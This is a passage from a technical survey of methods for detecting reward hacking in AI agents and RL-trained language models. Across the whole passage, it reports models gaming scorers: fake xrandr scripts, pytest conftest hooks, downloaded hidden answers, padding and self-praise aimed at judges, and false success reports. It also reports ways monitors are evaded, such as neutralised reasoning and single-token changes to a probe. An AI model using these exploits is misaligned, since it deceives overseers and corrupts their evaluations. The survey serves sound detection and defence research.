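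Judges were good at identifying mechanical exploits, such as modified tests, but much worse at identifying hacks that depend on context, such as the use of leaked information. This helps explain why the results on TRACE look so much worse than those Gabor and colleagues report in *EvilGenie*. *EvilGenie* praises judges for their performance on unambiguous cases, whereas TRACE's creators deliberately made its cases difficult.

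How well a judge detects exploits also depends on what it is shown. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a panel of LLMs that reviewed only the submissions and their reported scores cleared 33 of 505 confirmed hacks.

Judges that see the whole run rely heavily on the agent's own commentary. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* reports how an LLM judge performed on the Terminal Wrench runs at a threshold that falsely flags 5% of honest runs. The judge caught 82% of the hacks when it could see the instruction to cheat and the agent's reasoning. It caught 62% after the dataset's creators removed the instruction and rewrote explicit references to hacking, and 44% when only the commands and their outputs remained. An evaluator who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, should therefore not expect the detection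 rates reported for full transcripts.

### Comparing many runs

A judge that reads one run has to decide whether a step is suspicious without knowing how other agents handled similar work. Deshpande and colleagues therefore also showed each judge groups of five or ten runs. GPT-5.2's macro F1 rose from 45% to 63%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 percentage points, the largest improvement of any model. Most of the improvement came from going from one run to five. The researchers stopped at ten because several of the models could read at most 200,000 tokens at once.

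The judges also became better at naming the type of hack as the share of benign runs in the group increased from 25% to 90%. Honest runs seem to provide the contrast that makes an exploit visible. This method could therefore fail when most runs in a group use the same exploit, because the exploit may look like the normal way to do the task. Adding reference solutions or runs from an older model might restore the contrast. Each run in TRACE has its own scenario, so the benchmark does not test comparisons between several attempts at the same task, which are probably the most useful kind.

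A method has to group or condense hundreds or thousands of runs before anyone can compare them. The monitoring tool Hodoscope and the Cybench audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues both do this. Sampling a few runs is not enough. The audit found 16 cheating runs among 464 successful ones, so a reviewer who read 20 of those 464 at random would have about an even chance of finding no cheating.

Comparing models can also show whether a task is at fault. If several models cheat on one task but not on others, that task's scorer is the obvious place to look. On 15 tasks from its version of CVE-Bench, CAISI found that several models had produced the required effect without exploiting the intended vulnerability. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but it instead flooded the server with data until the server stopped responding.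 These unintended solutions were concentrated in a few tasks, where different models had found the same loophole.

A run can stand out because the agent exploited the scorer or because it had a better idea than its competitors, so a person or a judge still has to examine the runs that the comparison selects.

### Classifiers on run embeddings

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar properties get similar lists. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained a small network (about 14 million parameters) to turn each Terminal Wrench run into an embedding of 128 numbers. Every training run had three yes-or-no labels: whether it earned the reward, whether it was a hack, and whether the agent had been told to cheat. The more of these labels differed between two runs, the further apart the training pushed their embeddings. A simple classifier, called a probe,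 then used the 128 numbers to estimate the probability that a run was a hack.

Almost all the difficulty was in the data. The instruction to cheat no longer appeared in the runs, but many agents still mentioned their assignment, and a classifier could have learned to spot those remarks instead of the cheating, so the researchers dropped 1,246 of the 3,632 hacks. They also kept all runs of a given task together, in either the training or the test data, so that the probe could not succeed by memorising tasks.

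Each detector's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen run with a hack higher than a randomly chosen run without one. The last column uses the threshold at which the detector flags 5% of the runs without hacks.

| Test runs | Detector | AUC | Hacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 690 | Probe | 0.947 | 83% |
| 442 | Probe | 0.965 | 91% |
| 442 | GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.951 | 71% |

The researchers' headline comparison is 83% for the probe against 71% for the judge, but these figures come from different sets of runs. The 442 runs leave out 248 in which the agent was instructed to cheat but did not produce a hack. The judge tends to flag such runs because the agent's reasoning still discusses cheating. On identical runs, the probe leads by more, 91% to 71%.

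That does not settle which detector is better at recognising cheating. In the set of 442, every hack comes from an agent that was told to cheat, and every other run comes from an agent that was not, so any surviving trace of the instruction would help separate the two groups. The set of 690 is a fairer test because many of its honest and failed runs also come from agents that were told to cheat, but the researchers give no result for the judge on it.

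The probe's main advantage is its low cost. The researchers roughly estimate that a GPT-5.4 judgment costs about a cent, and a pass through the small network costs about a ten-thousandth of that. An operator could check every run with the probe and pay for a judge or a person to review only the runs it flags.

The detector's weakness is that it depends on the agent's written reasoning. When the researchers removed that text, detection fell from 83% to 9%. A second network, trained only on actions and their outputs, reached 23%. It recognised hacks in which the agent openly searched for the checking scripts, but missed many that consisted of ordinary file browsing. In another test, Claude Haiku rewrote the reasoning of 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language and left the commands unchanged. Seven of them then escaped detection.

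The probe is also easy to fool deliberately. The researchers built an artificial sequence that the probe rated as almost certainly clean, then changed a single token, which raised the probe's estimated probability of a hack to 88%. The training data came from only three agent models, and nobody has tested the probe on others. It reads at most 4,096 tokens, so it may miss the later part of a long run.

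To find out what the probe relied on, the researchers deleted each action separately and measured how much the probe's score changed. In hacked runs, more than half of the effect came from the first fifth of the actions, typically where the agent inspected the tests or the scorer. Deleting the most influential action reduced the probe's detection rate on the 442 runs from 91% to 64%, and the judge's from 71% to 60%. The two detectors evidently use some of the same evidence, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. The deletions show only which actions made a run look suspicious, and those may not be the actions that earned the run its score.

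### Measuring how much reasoning a model needed

Sometimes the written reasoning looks honest even though the answer comes from a shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a detector for such cases called Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE). It is called the "truncation method" here to avoid confusion with the unrelated TRACE benchmark.

In one experiment, each mathematics problem was preceded by its correct answer, disguised as the problem's number. A model trained on these problems learned to copy the number while writing out what looked like a calculation. It solved 75% of problems when the number was right, 20% when there was no number, and 1% when the number was wrong. A model trained without the loophole solved about 27% in all three conditions. The researchers used this kind of substitution to label individual hacks, counting a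 correct answer as a hack if it became wrong when they supplied a wrong number.

The truncation method assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem. The evaluator cuts the model's reasoning off after 10% of its length, makes the model answer immediately, and averages the reward over several answers. Repeating this at 20%, 30% and so on gives a curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. A model that solves a hard problem legitimately earns little until near the end, so the area under its curve is small. A model that copied the answer can earn the reward almost from the start, however much reasoning it goes on to write. The evaluator flags a run if its area exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

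The researchers compared the method with LLM monitors that read the reasoning. On mathematics, its F1 scores for detecting hacks were 0.88 to 0.96, compared with 0.39 to 0.83 for a monitor with 72 billion parameters. On programming, it scored 0.59 to 0.65, compared with 0.05 to 0.46 for a monitor with 32 billion. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models, which are far weaker than current judges, and the models under test were also small. A current judge might narrow the gap, but it still couldn't detect hacks that leave no evidence in the reasoning.

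The method can also help find an unknown loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained a model on a set of problems, about a quarter of which had the disguised answer. They sorted the responses into two groups by truncation score and asked an LLM how the groups differed. The LLM identified the problem numbers as the loophole, but it did not when they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead.

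This procedure requires the evaluator to resume the model from the middle of its reasoning, so a saved transcript is not enough. For an agent, the evaluator would also have to restore the environment to the same point. The method works poorly on problems that a model can solve or guess without much reasoning, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model was already cheating before training, the threshold will be too high.

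Measuring effort would probably also work badly on task 1219, because an agent that builds fake packages or a fake display server may need as many steps as one that installs the real driver. Effort is a much more useful signal for exploits that reveal the answer than for exploits that take a lot of work to build.

### What a flag is worth

An evaluator cannot predict how many of a detector's flags will be correct in practice from its test-set accuracy alone, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of runs that are actually hacks. For example, if the probe kept its 83% detection rate and 5% false positive rate from the 690 runs, the share of correct flags in 10,000 new runs would still depend on how many of those runs were hacks.

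If 1% of 10,000 runs are hacks, the probe flags 83 of the 100 hacks and 495 of the 9,900 other runs, so only about 14% of its flags are correct. If 30% are hacks, it flags 2,490 of the 3,000 hacks and 350 of the 7,000 other runs, so about 88% of its flags are correct. With detection rate d, false-positive rate f and base rate p, the share of correct flags is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Both situations are realistic, since the Frontier Hazard Tracker's rates for current models range from below 1% to above 60%. The probe's figures come from a test set at the higher end, with 32% hacks. An evaluator who tried the detector on a similar set would greatly overestimate how well it would perform on a model that rarely cheats.

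The share of flagged runs is also a bad estimate of the cheating rate. In the example with 1% hacks, the probe flags 5.8% of all runs. Subtracting f from the flagged share and dividing by d − f recovers the correct 1%. But when hacks are rare, a small error in f changes the result a lot. If the true false-positive rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply that 2.3% of the runs were hacks. An error of that size is quite possible, because the 5% estimate rests on only about 23 falsely flagged runs in the test set.

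Although only 14% of the probe's flags are correct, it reduces the number of runs to read from 10,000 to 578, but it misses 17 hacks. A second detector could reduce the reading further. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 74% of the runs flagged by both would be hacks, and they would include 69 of the original 100. The deletion experiment suggests that a judge's errors would not be fully independent of the probe's, so the real improvement would be smaller.

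### Attempts, exploits and successful exploits

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish an agent that only looked for the answer key from one that used it to pass. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses graded labels instead. The benchmark has 20 tasks in which an agent must repair a faulty production system while the system keeps serving traffic. An LLM judge reads each run and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

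A run that scores at least 0.3 counts as an attempt. Attempts include probing for solution files and other questionable actions that mostly had no effect on the outcome. A run that scores at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, which typically means the agent planned to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair. An exploit is successful if it also earned the reward.

The tiers are only as stable as the judge's scores. Fu and colleagues had four models judge the same 3,000 runs, and 2,272 runs received a score from all four.

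| Judge | Any flag | Exploit tier | Refused to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% | 696 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% | 11 |

Depending on the judge, between about a seventh and two thirds of the runs look suspicious. The judges agreed much more on how to rank the runs by suspiciousness. The rank correlation between the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra was 0.85, although Astra flagged more than three times as many runs. The two judges used different parts of the scale, so a cut-off of 0.3 does not mean the same thing for both. An evaluator should set the cut-off separately for each judge, using runs that people have labelled, and set it again whenever the judge changes.

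Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score almost a quarter of the runs. If those runs were more suspicious than average, the comparison understates how much cheating there was. Fu and colleagues do not claim that any of the four judges is the most accurate.

A judge can also mistake an error for deception. Fu and colleagues modified one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. These reports were false, but in every case the agent had run a test that succeeded before the fault returned. The agents were overconfident, but a judge given only the report and the final state of the system would have labeled them as lying.

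Even the strictest tier requires only that an exploit and a reward occur in the same run, so a further test is needed to show that the exploit caused the reward.

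## Detecting exploits of LLM judges and learned reward models

A written answer that exploits an LLM judge contains no evidence as clear as the fake program an agent leaves on the machine when it replaces xrandr in SETA task 1219. The answer may have unnecessary headings, a confident tone, padding and a closing claim that it has met every requirement. No rule forbids these features, and some may help the reader. The answer is a hack only to the extent that these features, rather than its quality, produced its score.

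*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why such exploits so often involve length, tone or formatting. A judge or reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can get the same score. Training favours the easiest way to raise the score, and a longer or more agreeable answer is easier to produce than a more accurate one. The problem grows as training moves the answers away from those the scorer learned from, which is the extremal mode of Goodhart's law.

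A judge that reads agent runs can look for a suspicious step. But to detect an exploit of the judge itself, researchers need to compare its score with something else, such as its score for an altered version of the same answer or the verdicts of other judges.

### Changing the format, then the content

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) presents the Evaluator Stress Test, which alters an answer and has the same judge score it again. The test assumes that a good answer's score should depend mainly on its content and should stay the same when only its format changes.

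Let J(y) be the judge's score for answer y. The evaluator makes five versions of y with the same content in a different format, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs or removing headings. The format sensitivity, Δfmt, is J(y) minus the average score of these versions. The evaluator then makes five versions that keep the format but change the content, and calculates the content sensitivity, Δcnt, in the same way. The test combines the two:

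G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The evaluator flags the answer if G exceeds a threshold τ. Akter and colleagues set τ to 0.6 using human-labelled validation examples.

The following numbers are invented, and ε is ignored.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Average score after format changes | 0.55 | 0.77 |
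| Average score after content changes | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Δfmt | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Δcnt | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| G | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Flagged at τ = 0.6 | Yes | No |

The judge gives the two answers almost equal scores. But the test flags answer A because it loses a third of its score when its format changes and very little when its content changes.

The test works only if a format change leaves the content unchanged. Akter and colleagues check this automatically with one model that measures similarity of meaning and another that tests whether each version implies the other. About 94% of format changes passed. For those that failed, the false-positive rate was 18.3% instead of 6.2%. Format changes must also keep the length within 5%, so an evaluator who suspects padding has to test for it separately.

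The content changes are a weaker part of the design. The definition calls for a change in content quality, but the text experiments used paraphrases of the answer or extracts of its key information, and these had to pass the same check for unchanged meaning. A good judge should give a faithful paraphrase nearly the same score, so Δcnt would be close to zero even for an excellent answer, and a trivial format effect could push G over the threshold. For instance, if Δfmt is 0.03 and Δcnt is 0.01, G is 0.75. Damaging the content, perhaps by deleting a key step or inserting an error, would make a better test.

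G is also unreliable when a content change raises the score. The paper's example of a format exploit has a Δfmt of 0.31 and a Δcnt of −0.12, which makes G about 1.6, although its stated range is 0 to 1. If Δcnt fell below −0.31, G would turn negative and the exploit would pass. An evaluator should therefore look at both differences as well as the ratio.

### What the guarantee covers

Akter and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far the judge overrates a flagged answer. Let H(y) be the score that people would give. If G exceeds τ, then on average

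J(y) − H(y) ≥ τ/(1 − τ) × Δcnt − δ − βM

The proof assumes that a valid change alters the human score by at most δ, with high probability, and that the automatic check misclassifies at most a share β of the changes. M is the largest change in the judge's score that any alteration causes. The argument is that people would score the reformatted answer about the same, so any points the judge deducts for the new format are points people would not have given.

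That last step needs a third assumption, that the judge does not underrate the reformatted version. Suppose people would give answer A 0.82 in any format. The judge's original score is then correct, but it scores plain paragraphs too low. The test still flags the answer, and even with a perfect check (δ and β both zero), the formula gives a gap of at least 0.09 when the true gap is zero.

The bound is also too loose to be of much use. Akter and colleagues put δ at up to 0.15, so for answer A the formula gives 1.5 × 0.06 − 0.15 = −0.06, and the last term lowers it further. Knowing that the gap is at least −0.06 rules out almost nothing. The bound gets weaker as Δcnt approaches zero, the purest case of a format exploit. With the third assumption added, the same argument supports a bound of Δfmt − δ − βM, which for answer A is 0.12 before subtracting the last term.

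### How accurate the stress test is

The researchers tested their method on 1,200 pairs of answers that people had labelled. The answers came from models trained on summarisation, instruction following, safety refusals and long-form questions, with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. None of the reported tests used a learned reward model on its own as the scorer, but the method should apply to one because it needs only a score.

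The abstract reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, which match the results for summaries judged by GPT-4. Over all four tasks, precision was 71.7% and recall was 75.2%. These figures are for three detectors combined: the stress test, a tracker for falling correlation between judge and human scores, and a check for invalid reasoning. Removing the stress test lowered the F1 score from 0.734 to 0.694.

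About 17% of the answers in this experiment were exploits, so precision would be lower for a model that exploits its judge less often.

The stress test alone found 76% of the exploits that depended on format, but only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattering agreement and invented citations. This is expected, because removing headings leaves an invented citation in place. The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of these three kinds. But it compares the judge's scores with human scores, so an evaluator who relies on it should plan to keep collecting human scores, even though Akter and colleagues describe the system as needing no further human labels after calibration.

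The abstract also claims 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall in games and simulated control tasks, but these figures are little evidence of how well the stress test works. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two figures for a set of six detectors, and the 2026 appendix describes the same six. They check for signs such as unusual action sequences and impossible scores, and none of them alters an episode and scores it again.

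### Comparing the training judge with a panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, May 2026) compares judges instead of versions of an answer. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met.

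One judge supplied the reward during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The panel's members come from different model families, so a quirk of one family should not affect all three. Only the judges differ between the two gradings, so a gap between the rewards must come from the judges, not the rubrics.

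To measure how much the model was exploiting the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers every 25 training steps. Of the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check, they calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected, which they call the exploitation rate. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison, in which judges without the rubric rated overall quality from 1 to 7.

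| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The increase in the exploitation rate is better evidence of hacking than its level. GPT-4o-mini's exploitation rate started at 39%, although it wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria on answers from the untrained model. Criteria whose verdict changes between two checks are probably the doubtful ones, where a judge makes most of its mistakes. That would produce a high rate even without hacking, but would not explain a rise of 26 percentage points.

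HealthBench, an outside benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, shows the same difference between the judges. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training.

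The researchers then examined 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also changed little during training, so the trained model was apparently producing more of the same exploits rather than new ones.

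### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

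On the seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and about one each for relevance and factual correctness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer but very hard to list every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell slightly.

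This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not run the obvious test, which is to reweight the rubrics and train again. They also trained only one model per configuration, so some differences between runs could be due to chance. The result still shows a limit of HealthBench as a check. About three quarters of its rubric weight is also for things an answer should contain, so a model that learned to include everything could score well on both the training rubrics and HealthBench.

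### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when the model begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting a bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against a rubric. A second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a chosen irrelevant feature, which is one of four: certain words, a fixed format, a friendly closing or praise of the answer itself.

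The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench, with one planted bias per run. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had raised the average reward by about 0.1 and the feature was also common among top-scoring answers. Since the bonus is 0.5, a 0.1 rise means about a fifth of all answers had the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent starting step. The brackets in the table give the range.

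| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

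The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers from the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was less common in successful ones. Hacking tended to start later when the ratio was low, presumably because ordinary training was discouraging the feature at first. There were only six runs, but the order holds within each set of tasks.

In the other two runs (friendly closings on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench), hacking never started. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced these features and would have needed more training to find them. A judge with a serious bias can therefore seem safe in a short training run.

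Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. In the HealthBench run with planted words, the feature's prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. An evaluator who checked every 25 steps, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, could miss the whole rise. The VerInstruct format bias spread much more slowly, taking 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. That format was hard for the model to produce. Even when asked, it succeeded in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier but barely changed how fast the format spread.

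Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs to find when hacking began. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, picks out a feature that may be earning the reward, and measures how common that feature is at steps in between. The table's last column gives the agent's estimates when it runs on Qwen3.5-plus. Four of the six fall within the reference range, and the other two are five and six steps early. The agent cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor, which judged a few answers at each of 16 fixed steps without comparing them, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

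The agent was better at identifying when the hack began than what it was. On the HealthBench run with planted words, it labelled the exploit "length inflation", even though it cited the planted phrase as evidence. A larger problem with the evaluation is that all six runs contained hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The researchers could have measured it on other runs they had, including the two in which hacking never started.

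### When the reference judges share the bias

A panel can expose an exploit only if the exploit does not also work on its members. If the panel also rewards self-praise, it will agree with the training judge, and the measured exploitation rate will be zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on scorers used in training, describes an experiment in which a model learned to exploit judges of any size that scored without reasoning first. When the training judge did reason, the model's answers also fooled the "gold" judge that was supposed to reveal hacking. They also won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. Training with the reasoning judge had evidently led the model to exploits that worked on other judges as well.

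In CHERRL, the VerInstruct model that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, a benchmark of verifiable instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the planted bias. But it scored higher on the LLM-judged Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favours some of the same patterns, though a two-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

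In the Scale study, the weak and strong training judges made the same kinds of errors, which is another reason for concern. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fundamental limits in how models check rubrics. If so, the panel presumably has those limits too. But both training judges are from OpenAI, so the shared errors may just be specific to that company's models.

Mahmoud and colleagues partly answer the objection by requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion, and they describe the resulting exploitation rates as lower bounds. This safeguard depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each member wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that an answer meets. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject only 0.1% of those criteria, but if their errors coincide, they will wrongly reject 10%. The rule also means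 that a single lenient member can hide an exploit.

The panel's members also reached macro F1 scores of 79% to 81% against human graders, which is about how well human graders agree with one another on published benchmarks. The researchers have still not ruled out that the panel and the training judges share failures.

The self-internalization gap is a measure that needs no judge. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. A shrinking gap suggests that the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria. The measure followed the panel's reward closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training without running a panel. However, the evidence for the measure is its agreement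 with the panel, and it can't reveal anything that the rubric leaves out.

CHERRL's clean and biased scores share the same rubric judge, so any bias the judge already had cancels out of the difference between them. To check the clean scores, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps and differed from the judge by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average doesn't show whether the judge was too generous, or whether its errors grew once hacking began. In a separate blinded check, five of the researchers looked for the planted features in 120 answers and all agreed on 85. This shows that people can recognise the features, but not that the clean judge measures quality.

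Even an unbiased panel may be stricter than the training judge, which would produce a constant gap between their scores without any hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares a training judge with a stronger one from another family, but declines to interpret the size of the gap.

Before relying on a panel of judges, an evaluator can test it by adding a suspected feature, such as self-praise, to ordinary answers and checking whether the panel's scores rise. This test finds only the biases that someone thought to check, so people still have to grade some answers. High-scoring answers from late in training are the most useful to grade, because a judge that agrees with people about ordinary answers may still be wrong about answers that training has shaped to exploit its weaknesses.

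## Reducing a hacked run to the actions that earned the score

A run can contain an exploit that did not affect the score, such as tampering with a file the scorer never read. Blocking that exploit would leave the real one open, so anyone repairing the scorer needs to know which actions earned the undeserved score. The most direct way to find out is to replay the run with some actions left out and see whether the scorer still awards the score.

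### Proof that the exploit earned the score

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained coding models with a scorer they knew to be exploitable. The scorer runs the submitted code under pytest and also loads other files the model wrote. A model can defeat it in three known ways: by writing code that ends the test program early with a success signal, by writing code that returns an object that counts as equal to anything, or by adding a conftest.py file with a hook that turns failures into passes, as on SWE-bench Verified.

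Hu and colleagues also wrote a strict scorer, used only for auditing. It calls the submitted function directly in a separate process and compares the output with the expected answer as text. None of the three mechanisms works against it. They count a submission as a confirmed reward hack only if it contains a known mechanism, passes the exploitable scorer and fails the strict one.

The cases below show why they need all three conditions.

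| Submission | Known mechanism | Exploitable scorer | Strict scorer | Confirmed hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution with a working hook | Yes | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Correct solution with a hook that never runs | Yes | Pass | Pass | No |
| Wrong solution with a broken hook | Yes | Fail | Fail | No |
| Correct solution in a format the strict scorer rejects | No | Pass | Fail | No |
| Wrong solution with an unknown mechanism | No | Pass | Fail | No |
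| Hard-coded answers to the test inputs | No | Pass | Pass | No |

An evaluator who only searched the code for known mechanisms would wrongly flag the second and third submissions, and one who only compared the two scorers would wrongly flag the fourth. The fifth and sixth are real hacks that the criterion misses. The fifth gives the same results as the fourth, so someone has to read such submissions to tell them apart. Hard-coding did occur in the experiment. Two of the four models earned some passes from the strict scorer, and Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to hard-coded test cases, which still pass because the strict scorer uses the same test inputs.

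The criterion could also be met without a hack. A correct solution might contain a useless hook and, for an unrelated reason, produce output that the strict scorer rejects. To rule this out, the evaluator can delete the hook and run the exploitable scorer again. If the submission still passes, it didn't need the hook. For an agent's run, the evaluator can delete actions and run the scorer again in the same way.

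### Pairing exploit runs with honest ones

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied exploits in longer runs. Three annotators reviewed each of 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public ones on three agent benchmarks. They found reward hacking in 314 runs and divided it into 419 exploit episodes, counting repeated tries by the same route as one episode and independent routes separately. For each episode, they recorded when the agent began looking for a weakness, when it prepared and first tried the exploit, when an action first succeeded, and when the exploit affected the outcome.

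To test their monitoring system, the researchers paired exploit runs with honest runs on the same task. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent must match billing records that belong to the same customer. One agent built a matching procedure from the records it was given. Another found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both received full marks. The task and scorer were the same in both runs, so the pair shows that an agent could earn the score honestly and narrows the search to what the two agents did differently. It can't show which difference mattered, because even two honest runs would differ in many ways.

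The labels also help separate an abandoned exploit from the one that worked. In a task written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, the agent tried to edit cached build files, but these edits never reached the scorer. The agent passed because its submitted source code turned off a check that the scorer relied on, so protecting the cached files would not have stopped the exploit.

The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. That is well after the early actions that most influenced the classifier in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. The two papers use different runs, but the gap suggests that the actions that make a run look suspicious are often not the ones that earn its score.

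Before reducing a run, an evaluator has to check that it earned an undeserved score. The 314 runs that Zheng and colleagues count include failed attempts, which are not reward hacks in the sense used here. In one SkillsBench task, an agent used the sandbox's management service to place its answer in a protected folder, but the scorer rejected the file and gave no reward. Using the benchmarks' ordinary records, the researchers could link almost none of the attempts to a reward. They also could not classify 43% of the enabling conditions, and they estimate that about half of those involved a weakness that the agent wrongly believed the scorer had.

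### What a causal slice is

A causal slice is a smallest set of actions in a hacked run that, replayed alone, still earns the undeserved score. To test a candidate set, the evaluator starts a fresh copy of the environment, replays only those actions in their original order, and runs the scorer. No model takes part in the replay, because it might find another exploit or solve the task.

The idea borrows from program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced around 1980. A program slice contains the statements that can affect a chosen value, and software usually finds them by analysing the code. That is difficult for an agent's run, which mixes shell commands, file edits and outside services whose dependencies nobody has written down. The experimental part of the idea comes from delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt developed to shorten an input that makes a program fail. *Delta Debugging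 for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes the method and adapts it to systems that behave differently from one run to the next.

The literature on agents has no settled term for a causal slice. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shortens agent runs by "trace minimization". *FALAT* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing failed runs and defines a "decisive step set" as a minimal set of steps whose correction would be enough to recover the expected outcome. A causal slice instead contains enough steps to keep the original outcome, so the two can differ in size if a run contains more than one working exploit.

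### Delta debugging on an eight-action run

The following run is invented. An agent is working on SETA task 1219, and for simplicity the scorer looks only at what xrandr prints. The agent:

1. lists the installed packages;
2. runs xrandr, which finds no display;
3. writes a script that prints the three required resolutions;
4. reads the driver's documentation;
5. writes a configuration file for the driver;
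6. replaces xrandr with the script;
7. runs the new xrandr to check its output;
8. writes a summary of its work.

The run needs both action 3 and action 6 to earn the score. Action 3 creates the script, and action 6 installs it where the scorer will run it.

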